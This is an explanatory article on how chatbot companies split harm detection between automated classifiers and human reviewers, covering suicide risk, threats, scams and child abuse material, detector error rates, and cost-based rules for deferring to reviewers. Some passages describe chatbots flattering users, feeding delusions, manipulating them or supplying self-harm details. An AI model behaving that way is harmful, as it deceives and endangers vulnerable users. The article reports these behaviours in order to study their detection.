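# Dividing harm detection between automated systems and people in AI conversations

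## The harms, the detectors and the possible responses

Harm detection in AI conversations means noticing that an exchange between a person and a chatbot is hurting someone, or may soon, and deciding what to do about it. The companies that run chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Meta AI), split this work between software and trained staff. Software can scan every message but often gets the meaning wrong in context. Staff judge context better in some cases but can read only a tiny share of the messages.

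*Beyond the Flag* (2026), a paper on measuring suicide risk, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 1.2 million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and to refer users who express them to crisis services.

### A conversation that drifts

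Suppose a sixteen-year-old named Ruth opens a chatbot on Monday for help with quadratic equations. On Tuesday she returns to the same conversation near midnight, works through two more problems and mentions that she has barely slept. On Wednesday, after failing the test, she writes that her parents would have an easier life without her to worry about. On Thursday she starts a new conversation and asks for help wording a message that gives her guitar to a friend. On Friday, in a third conversation, she asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous.

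A detector is any automated system that marks, or flags, messages, conversations or accounts as possibly harmful. The simplest detector, a list of words, would flag nothing from Monday to Thursday. It might flag Friday's question, but parents and nursing students ask the same thing. A language model that reads the whole first conversation has more evidence to use. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that psychologists treat the feeling of being a burden on others as one source of the desire for suicide. A detector would have to read across conversations to connect the guitar with the painkiller. Even then, the text would not show whether Ruth has tried to kill herself before, whether there are tablets in the house, or whether she is writing a short story.

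### Who can harm whom

Ruth is a danger to herself. Some other users plan to hurt somebody else, and then the company has to think about a possible victim who may never have used its product.

The chatbot can also cause harm itself. Sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful, can feed a delusion. A chatbot may also manipulate its user, which means bypassing the person's judgment through deception or by exploiting a weakness. Or it may show an extractive pattern, in which it repeatedly draws money, time, personal data or attachment out of someone against their interests.

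Finally, a user can use the chatbot to harm a third person. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to romance scammers and influence operations. Such cases are hard for a detector to catch because the victim writes none of the messages to the chatbot, and the person who does is not in distress.

These directions of harm can overlap. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a study of the companion app Replika, sorts cases by who started the harm and how directly the AI took part. An AI that starts the harm and carries it out, for example by verbally abusing the user, is a perpetrator. One that suggests or normalises self-harm but leaves the act to the user is an instigator. When the user starts the harm, the AI is a facilitator if it supplies tools or help and an enabler if its part is indirect. A chatbot that answered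 Ruth's Friday question by naming a dose would be a facilitator. A detector therefore has to read the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages.

### The layers of protection

The first response is the model's own reply. Anthropic shapes Claude's replies with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers during training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold instructions that would help someone commit violence but still answer factual or historical questions about it. The reply reaches the user immediately but doesn't alert anyone else.

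Detectors run alongside the model. Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a case in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

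The next layer is human review, in which a trained person reads a flagged case in context and decides what happens. OpenAI says it uses this layer because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent. The last layer is action, which the company can take on the session, on the account or outside the chat. Some actions happen without human review, such as the banner with crisis resources that Anthropic's classifier shows automatically. In contrast, OpenAI has a person check every alert it sends to a user's chosen contact.

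One safeguard can make up for the failures of another. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI searched 20,000 real conversations with its mental health chatbot, Ash, for cases that Ash's live detector had missed. Slingshot used a separate language model for the search, and clinicians then confirmed 80 missed conversations that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In 77 of them, Ash's own reply had already offered crisis resources. The search could itself have overlooked cases, so 80 is a minimum. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot.

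### What a detector can read

Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish five units of analysis: a single message, a whole conversation, several conversations, an account, and signals from outside the service. The choice of unit changes both what a detector can find and how well it appears to perform.

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, generated conversations between chatbots and simulated patients and had licensed psychologists mark where risk appeared. A detector from the health company Sword Health caught 92 percent of the risky conversations but only 57 percent of the risky messages. One flag anywhere is enough to catch a conversation, so a detector can miss many risky messages and still score well on conversations.

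Part of the gap comes from the psychologists, who did not always agree on when risk began. When more than one judged a conversation unsafe, they picked the same message 61 percent of the time. Timing still matters if the aim is to change the next reply. Of 264 risky conversations, the detector first flagged risk at the same point as the psychologists in 146, earlier in 5, later in 92, and never in 21.

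A whole conversation also shows whether risk factors recur. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tracks these factors in chatbot replies and finds that a factor present in one reply tends to appear again in the next, and to occur alongside others. The paper treats a single detection as too little evidence of psychological harm, and repeated or combined detections as more informative.

A model's trained responses can also become less reliable in long conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86 percent of longer scenarios. The two tests used different material, so length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI has likewise found that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

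A detector would need to read across several conversations to assess Ruth's last three days. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one method. A specially trained model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a reader cannot work out how often ChatGPT still fails.

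Such context also helps with private language. One Ash user had explained a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". Stamatis and colleagues found that the detector did not respond when the user later wrote only in the code.

An account contains information that no single conversation does. OpenAI uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, and after a ban it looks for the person's other accounts.

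Signals from outside the service would often be the most useful, but they are the hardest to get. Saltz and Leibowicz write that nothing indicates future risk more reliably than past suicide attempts and self-injury, but most AI systems can't see that history. Each wider unit also reduces privacy, because a company has to keep some record of what Ruth said on Wednesday to connect it with what she said on Friday.

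### How to count a detector's mistakes

In a hypothetical set of ten conversations, four are harmful and six are harmless. A detector flags five of them, three harmful and two harmless. Four terms describe the result.

- The **base rate** is how common the harm is among everything the detector reads: four in ten.
- **Recall**, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags: three of four. The fourth is a miss.
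- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that the detector leaves alone: four of six. The other two are false alarms.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: three of five.

In real traffic the base rate is far lower. Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 Ash conversations at random and had clinicians read them without seeing the software's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, or 1 percent. The language model that Slingshot used for its search had flagged eleven, including all six. Its recall was 100 percent and its specificity 99.2 percent (589 of 594), but its precision was only 55 percent (six of eleven). Slingshot accepted the false alarms because clinicians would check the flags. With only six cases, the true recall could be as low as 54 percent.

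Precision falls further as the harm gets rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful rather than one in a hundred. Among 100,000 conversations, a detector with Slingshot's recall and specificity would flag all 100 harmful ones and about 840 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in nine would be correct. The rate of harm on a general chatbot is likely to be closer to one in a thousand, because most people there want help with code or homework, whereas Ash is a mental health product.

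All of these figures depend on what counts as a harmful case. Slingshot's study counted conversations in which clinicians recognised suicidal thoughts or self-injury, rather than later suicide attempts. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A correct flag can also give too little detail to act on. According to *Beyond the Flag*, the moderation tools that many chatbot developers rely on don't distinguish between a passive wish to be dead and an active plan with the means at hand, which call for different responses.

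### Responses from lightest to gravest

| Response | What happens | How far the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The company records the flag; the user notices nothing | Almost fully, by deleting the record |
| Changed reply | The model asks about safety, answers more carefully or refuses part of a request | Mostly, in the next reply |
| Crisis banner | The service shows a helpline or other resources | Almost fully; the user can also ignore it |
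| Session termination | The user cannot continue the conversation, but the account stays open | Partly; the user can start again but may not |
| Account action | The company limits, suspends or bans the account | Largely, on appeal, though the user loses access in the meantime |
| Notice to a relative or friend | Someone in the user's life learns of the concern | Hardly; a correction does not erase what the person has learned |
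| Police referral or active rescue | Police receive a report about the user, or police or an ambulance go to a suicidal person | Not at all once they have arrived |

The order is approximate. A ban may hurt a lonely user more than a message to a friend whom the user picked in advance.

Session termination is the hardest response to place. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user appears fixated on violence, and that several such endings might lead to an account pause (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Ending a chat withholds help from a user who is planning an attack, but it may take away the only company someone like Ruth has at that moment. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a person in crisis may itself harm them, and that a phone number on a screen is not necessarily adequate support. Clinicians prefer a warm handoff,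 in which the helper stays with the person until someone else takes over.

Alerting a relative or friend is a form of crisis escalation, which means bringing in someone from outside the chat because a life may be at risk. Schemes differ considerably in how far the user consents to the alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional scheme in which an adult nominates another adult as their contact. ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert this contact, a trained reviewer checks the case, and the alert gives a general reason without including any of the conversation. Under Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the alert goes to a supervising parent, whom the teenager may not have chosen to tell.

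The number of reports OpenAI sends to outside bodies varies widely by recipient. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin. In the first half of the year, it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

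Active rescue, with or without the person's consent, is rarer still, if it happens at all. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and in early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did. They note in their primer that police visits can be dangerous for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence, and that many people already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being forced into hospital. If chatbot companies began sending the police, some of those people might also stop telling the chatbot, and the detectors would then find fewer of them.

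## Deciding when a machine may act alone

When Ruth asks on Friday how much of a painkiller is dangerous, software can put a helpline on her screen within a second. A trained reviewer would take longer, but might read all three conversations and notice the guitar. The company has to decide in advance which cases software may handle alone and which must wait for a person. The decision depends on the response as well as the harm, since an unnecessary police visit is a much more serious mistake than an unnecessary banner.

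### Five questions about a harm

1. Does the harm show in the text of the conversation?
2. Do experts agree on which cases are harmful?
3. Does the judgment need facts from outside the chat?
4. How fast must help come?
5. Can the company undo the response?

Some harms are contained in a single file or sentence. An image of child abuse, for example, is harmful whatever else the conversation contains. Delusions, however, tend to build up over a conversation. Fortune (2025) describes how Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user with no history of mental illness, spiralled into paranoia for around three weeks before he broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. A detector that reads one message at a time is poorly suited to finding this kind of harm.

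The text can also contain information that nobody else has. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, disclosed her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025.

Expert agreement matters because developers train and test detectors on cases that people have labelled. If the experts disagree about the labels, nobody can say how often the detector is right. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses to serious mental health situations and agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. This is modest, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. The clinicians rated the chatbot's answers rather than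 the danger to the user, but a company has to judge both. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged in October 2026 that experts remain unsure how best to handle such crises.

Disagreement about a case is not always a reason to send it to a reviewer. If ten clinicians would split six to four, the outcome depends on which of them is on shift. A written policy or a milder response may be fairer.

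Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study in which the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about suicide. The chatbots were largely consistent on questions that the researchers had rated as very high or very low risk, but varied on the questions in between. If detectors behave the same way, software could handle the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

When a judgment depends on facts that are missing from the chat, review by company staff doesn't supply them, and somebody has to ask the user or a person who knows the user. Rottenberg's mother knew about her daughter's insomnia, anxiety and depression, while Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. A reviewer at OpenAI would have seen only the conversation with ChatGPT.

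The chatbot can ask some questions itself, such as whether the user has a suicide plan, which a reviewer reading the log afterwards cannot do. Crisis services train members of the public as "gatekeepers", who ask a person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one person they consulted proposed this role for chatbots, but they also warn that most AI systems cannot ask for a medical history safely and in compliance with American health privacy law.

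When a case needs a fast response, the response is often hard to undo. A romance scam may run for weeks, so a decision about the scammer's account can usually wait until morning. Ruth's question on Friday may need a response within an hour, but a call to her parents or the police would be hard to take back.

A company can avoid part of this conflict by splitting the response between the automated system and human reviewers, as OpenAI does in its Trusted Contact scheme. As soon as the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notification, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If a reviewer recognises a false alarm, the user has read an unnecessary message, but their contact is not notified.

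### Applying the questions to seven harms

The entries in this table are judgments based on the five questions, and a company with better detectors or slower reviewers might reasonably change some of them.

| Harm | Best detector | Need for human review | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material | Hash matching for known files, a classifier for new ones | Little for exact matches, much for new files | Software blocks the file; a person confirms new material before a report |
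| Suicidal statements | A language model that reads whole conversations | None for a helpline; always before anyone outside learns of it | Software changes the reply; a trained reviewer decides on an alert |
| Threats to others | A language model, plus the account's history | Always before a police referral | Software refuses to help with the attack; senior reviewers decide on a referral |
| Scams | Patterns across an account and any linked accounts | Before a permanent ban, and on appeal | Software limits the account; a person decides on a ban |
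| Manipulation by the chatbot | A second model that audits the chatbot's replies | On samples, to confirm a pattern | Safety staff change the model, and outsiders check their work |
| Dependence | Patterns of use over weeks | Little for each user; experts define the problem | The user, after a prompt from the software |
| Delusion | A language model that reads weeks of conversation | Before any step beyond a changed reply | Software stops affirming the belief; a reviewer with clinical training decides on more |

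Child abuse material comes closest to justifying full automation, because people agree on what it is and the evidence is in the file. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a classifier called Safer from Thorn, an American nonprofit. When a file matches a known one, a person has already made the judgment. A new file still needs one, and a mistaken report could expose an innocent person to a criminal investigation.

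Manipulation by the chatbot is unusual because the company's own product is at fault. The main remedy is to change the model, which affects every user, so staff need evidence of a pattern more than a verdict on one conversation. Software is well suited to finding such patterns. OpenAI has used AI judges to look for faults in the model's behaviour across millions of conversations. The judges found problems that users had described, problems that showed only in a shift of tone, and some that users apparently could not perceive and so could not report.

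Identifying emotional dependence relies heavily on facts outside the chat. OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A reviewer can see from a log that someone talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day, but not whether they have stopped seeing their friends, which the user knows. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, which is a reason for outside experts to define the problem. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* argues that the company is trying to reduce emotional dependence in some distressed users while it builds products that people will feel they can't live without.

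### When a reviewer is worth the cost

Deferral means that a detector hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. Four numbers determine when deferral pays:

- p is the probability that the case is harmful, given what the detector has read.
- a is the cost of acting wrongly, for example by sending the police to someone who was writing a short story.
- b is the cost of wrongly doing nothing.
- r is the cost of a review.

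The costs can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If the software does nothing, the expected cost is p × b, because the case is harmful with probability p. If the software acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × a, because the case is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the software defers, the cost is r, because the reviewer always makes the right choice.

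Review has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when r is less than p × b, so p must be above r/b. It has a lower expected loss than acting when r is less than (1 − p) × a, so p must also be below 1 − r/a. Review is therefore the best option when p lies between r/b and 1 − r/a. The software should leave the case alone below that range and act above it.

No such range exists when r/b is larger than 1 − r/a. The company then has only two sensible options, acting or doing nothing, and acting is better when p is above a/(a + b).

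Two examples with invented costs show how much depends on the response.

| | Crisis banner | Police visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly (a) | 0.1 | 50 |
| Cost of wrongly doing nothing (b) | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of a review (r) | 1 | 1 |
| Review pays when p is between | Never | 1% and 98% |
| With no reviewer, act when p is above | about 1% | about 33% |

For the banner, 1 − r/a is −9, which is lower than any probability, because a review would cost ten times as much as the mistake it could prevent. The software should show the banner whenever the probability of harm is above about 1 percent, even though most people who see it at that level won't need it. For the police visit, a review costs very little compared with either mistake, so the software should decide alone only when it is almost certain.

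Suppose a detector that sees only Ruth's Friday message puts the probability of danger at 5 percent, and one that has read all three conversations puts it at 60 percent. Either figure justifies showing a banner immediately, but a reviewer should still check the case before anyone contacts the police. The better detector would still be useful because it could move Ruth up the reviewers' queue.

This reasoning goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to decide, which researchers call the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule for two classes has a single rejection cost, c. The classifier decides alone when the probability is below c or above 1 − c, and rejects cases in between. This is the rule above when both kinds of mistake have a cost of 1. If c is 0.2, the classifier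 makes the same decision at any probability above 80 percent, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96. A detector therefore has to be accurate mainly near the two thresholds.

Later work has extended the rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) covers cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as is nearly always true in harm detection. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty for rejection can vary from case to case. A reviewer can read a two-line threat in seconds but might need an afternoon for three weeks of delusional conversation. The higher penalty for long conversations narrows the range in which review is worthwhile, which is awkward because they are often the hardest for software to judge.

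Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice, according to the 2018 paper. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier research by Fumera and colleagues had shown that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors, and they proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A company has to check how many of the cases that a detector scores at 0.99 turn out to be harmful, rather than assume that 99 percent are. If the true share were 80 percent, a company that followed the police example would send officers to a harmless person one time in five.

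### When the reviewer is wrong or late

Real reviewers miss some dangerous cases and act on some harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80 percent of the dangerous cases and 90 percent of the harmless ones. The expected cost of a review then has three parts:

- r, the review itself;
- p × 0.2 × b, for dangerous cases that the reviewer dismisses;
- (1 − p) × 0.1 × a, for harmless cases on which the reviewer acts.

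With the police costs from the table, review now pays between about 7 and 68 percent instead of between 1 and 98.

The lower limit rises because a reviewer who is wrong about one harmless case in ten will send the police to some people whom the software would have left alone. More surprisingly, the upper limit implies that software should call the police without review when p is above 68 percent. If the detector puts the probability of danger at 80 percent and the reviewer then finds nothing wrong, the probability falls only to 47 percent, because this reviewer misses a fifth of dangerous cases. That is still above the 33 percent at which a police visit becomes the better choice, so the review would not change the decision.

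Few people would be comfortable with software calling the police on that basis, and with good reason. The calculation assumes that the detector's 80 percent figure is right and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, although both read the same text and the same piece of fiction might fool them both. It is more sensible for a company with weak reviewers to get better evidence before it does anything drastic, for instance by adding a second reviewer or asking the user directly. Evidence on human judgment has to settle the separate question of whether human reviewers are in fact better than software.

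In learning to defer, developers train a detector to account for the strengths and biases of the later decision-maker, as David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train the classifier and the rule for handing over cases together, using examples of the expert's decisions. Chow's rule hands over cases in which the software's confidence is low, while a system that learns to defer hands over those in which the person is likely to do better. The two sets can differ. If neither software nor staff can tell fiction from intent in a certain kind of message, a review takes staff time without improving accuracy. The software should defer, even when its confidence is high, if it misclassifies local slang that staff understand.

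Review also takes time, and harm can continue during the wait. Let d be this extra harm in a dangerous case, so that a perfect review has an expected cost of r + p × d. Review is then the best choice when p lies between r/(b − d) and (a − r)/(a + d). With the police costs and d = 20, the range runs from 1.25 to 70 percent. With d = 50, it runs from 2 to 49 percent. Slow review mainly strengthens the case for acting at once. If the review comes too late to prevent any harm, d equals b and the company gains nothing by waiting.

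Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A company can hire more people, but it can also reduce d directly by taking a mild, reversible step while the case waits. The immediate message in Trusted Contact and a helpline banner for Ruth both serve this purpose.

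### Who sets the costs

The rule can be applied only after somebody has assigned values to a, b and r. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) states this requirement for Chow's rule and looks for comparisons between classifiers that hold whatever the costs are. The paper assumes that rejecting a case never costs more than misclassifying it. That assumption fails for the crisis banner, so a company has to choose the numbers.

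At present, companies mostly decide how to weigh missed cases against unnecessary flags, usually without writing the weights down. The threshold they set for a flag implies a ratio between the two mistakes. If a company with no reviewers shows a banner once the estimated chance of harm reaches 1 percent, it is treating a missed case as about a hundred times worse than an unnecessary banner.

The company bears only some of these costs. It pays all of the reviewers' wages and may face a lawsuit if a user dies, but the person who opens the door to armed police suffers most of the harm from a wrongful visit. A company that counted only its own losses might rate that mistake at 5 instead of 50. It would then let software send the police without review when p is above 80 percent, rather than 98. Someone who belongs to a group at greater risk of police violence might rate a wrongful visit at 500.

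Disagreement about how bad a wrongful visit is matters less when a person reviews cases. Without a reviewer, the risk at which a police visit becomes worthwhile rises from about 5 to 83 percent as the harm assigned to a wrongful visit rises from 5 to 500. With an accurate reviewer, the software always starts deferring at 1 percent, and only the point above which it acts alone changes, from 80 to 99.8 percent. A company that is unsure how bad a wrongful visit would be therefore has an extra reason to pay for good reviewers.

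Human review costs wages and also reduces users' privacy. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Safety review has a different purpose, but it also lets a stranger read someone's private conversation. If the alarm was false, the user loses some privacy without any benefit.

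Clinicians don't decide these trade-offs alone. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care and work within enforceable legal limits on when and how to act, for example when they call the police. No equivalent rules cover chatbots in general, although laws such as California's now fix some of the choices. At a workshop that Partnership on AI held in March 2026, participants from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups broadly agreed that companies should not measure their systems only against their own standards. A sensible first step would be for each company to publish its thresholds and the trade-offs behind them, so that clinicians, regulators and users could object.

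### Why rare harms overload reviewers

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It does not appear to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups.

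These figures are rough, and OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change them considerably. The suicide estimate for users also covers only explicit signs, so it would probably leave out someone like Ruth from Monday to Thursday.

Among one million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. Both figures are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's system. The detector flags 1,425 of the 1,500 and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Of the 11,410 flags, 12.5 percent are correct.

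If each flag takes six minutes to review, the work takes 1,141 hours a week, which requires about 38 reviewers reading for 30 hours each. The next table scales the example to 800 million weekly users, the figure Platformer used in October 2025, and to 1.2 billion, the figure an OpenAI product lead gave in November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra.

| Each week | 1 million users | 800 million users | 1.2 billion users |
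|---|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs | 1,500 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Correct flags | 1,425 | 1.14 million | 1.71 million |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 8.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Misses | 75 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Hours of review | 1,141 | 913,000 | 1.37 million |
| Reviewers needed | 38 | 30,400 | 45,600 |

The last column assumes that the rate has not changed since 2025, and it may overstate the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its own study that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can lead to double counting. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated workload by less than the headcount, because a person with two accounts can set off two flags.

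Most of the reviewers' work comes from false alarms, so improving specificity helps far more than improving recall. If the detector caught all 1,500 people, precision would rise only from 12.5 to about 13 percent. If specificity rose from 99 to 99.9 percent, false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and nearly 59 percent of flags would be correct. Eight reviewers per million users could then handle the flags, rather than 38. A company might achieve part of this improvement by having a slower, more capable model reread every flag, though some additional cases would be missed.

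Making more judgments per user can make the problem worse. The example assumes one judgment per user per week. If the detector judged each conversation separately with the same specificity, a harmless user with ten conversations in a week would have ten chances to set off a false alarm. If the errors were independent, nearly 10 percent of such users would be flagged at least once that week. A company that quotes a specificity of 99 percent should therefore say whether the figure applies to messages, conversations or people.

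OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The number it can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. In the example, the average flag has a 12.5 percent chance of being correct. This is far above the 1 percent needed to justify a banner, so the software can show one to all 11,410 users without review. That chance is far too low to send police automatically, so even the imperfect reviewer described earlier would be worth consulting first.

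This comparison overstates the case for a police visit, because p has to be the probability of the harm that the response would prevent. The 12.5 percent is the chance that a flagged user has shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, not the chance that the user will attempt suicide tonight. If correctly flagged users died by suicide at Litman's rate of three or four in a hundred, the chance that a given flagged user would die by suicide would be about half a percent at most. That is below the 1 percent needed for even a perfect review to be worthwhile in the police example. Before a reviewer considers a police visit, a detector or the chatbot has to separate the few users with a plan and the means at hand from the many who are in distress.

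This sorting also makes staffing manageable. Suppose that one flag in twenty is serious enough for the company to consider contacting someone outside the chat, and that software handles the rest with changed replies and banners. Two reviewers per million users could then read the serious cases. For 800 million users, that would take about 1,600 people, which is a large team but one that a company of OpenAI's size could employ.

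If the company has too few reviewers, r must include more than six minutes of wages, because every case a reviewer opens leaves another unread. Suppose this raises r from 1 to 10 in the police example. Even with perfect reviewers, review would then be worthwhile only at probabilities between 10 and 80 percent. If r rose above about 33, review would never be worthwhile, and the rule would leave the decision about contacting the police to software. The company can avoid that by hiring more reviewers, or by deciding in advance that nobody contacts the police when no reviewer is free.

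## Detecting suicide risk, threats and child abuse material

The rate of false alarms varies widely with the type of harm. Software can recognise a known photograph of child abuse with very few errors. It also catches most open statements of suicidal intent, but it does worse with indirect signs, such as Ruth's message about her guitar.

### How the detectors work

Hash matching compares the fingerprint, or hash, of each upload with those of confirmed abuse material. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture. PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, turns every picture into 256 ones and zeros, and two pictures match if only a few of these differ. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists PDQ along with collections of hashes from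 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation. Hash matching can't detect abuse pictures that nobody has confirmed yet, because their hashes aren't in these collections.

A word list is easy to run and inspect, but it flags "this homework is killing me" much as it would a real warning. Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action* describes the company NeuroFlow running a list of suicidal expressions over its users' journal entries. Of 425 flagged users, 58 percent might otherwise have gone unnoticed, because they had skipped the standard depression questionnaire or had not reported suicidal thoughts on it. The study included only flagged users, so it could not measure how many at-risk users the list missed.

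A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documents a commercial image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The software converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and deletes the original. The classifier then turns the embedding into two scores that add up to 1, one for abuse material and one for everything else. The company chooses the score at which it raises a flag. A classifier can recognise a new picture if it resembles the training examples, but a company that changes its definition of harm usually has to retrain the classifier.

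A language model can judge a whole conversation against a written policy. OpenAI has an internal model of this kind called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained it to make consistent judgments and explain them, and can update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. But reasoning takes more computing power and time.

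The cost grows quickly in long conversations. If the language model rereads the whole conversation after each new message, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages over a conversation of 100. Running the model only on what a small classifier has flagged saves money, but cases the classifier misses never reach the model.

### Child abuse material

Possessing child abuse material is a crime in most countries, and American federal law requires an online service that learns of apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law does not require the service to search for it, so a company without detectors may have very little to report.

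OpenAI's 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026 covered 126,226 pieces of content. TechStory gives 75,027 reports for the same months of 2025 and 947 for 2024. The increase is a poor measure of how much abuse has grown, because ChatGPT has gained users and detection may have improved. The total also doesn't show how many people were reported, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or file and includes supplements to earlier reports in the count. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police for investigation.

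New abuse images are harder to detect than known ones because a classifier has to estimate how old a person looks and whether a scene is sexual. A parent's photograph of a rash, taken for a doctor, can resemble abuse material. Generative AI has also made new abuse images easier to produce. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* cites more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse content that the Internet Watch Foundation recorded in the first half of 2025, 14 percent more than a year earlier.

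On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for new child abuse material, free to organisations it approves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. OpenAI expects it to flag 48 percent fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. If 52 flags contain as many abusive images as 100 did before, each flag is about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be correct.

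Human reviewers still need to check the classifier's flags. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, another early tester, one flagged case in four led to a ban. A company that reported every flag automatically would therefore probably report some innocent people. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC.

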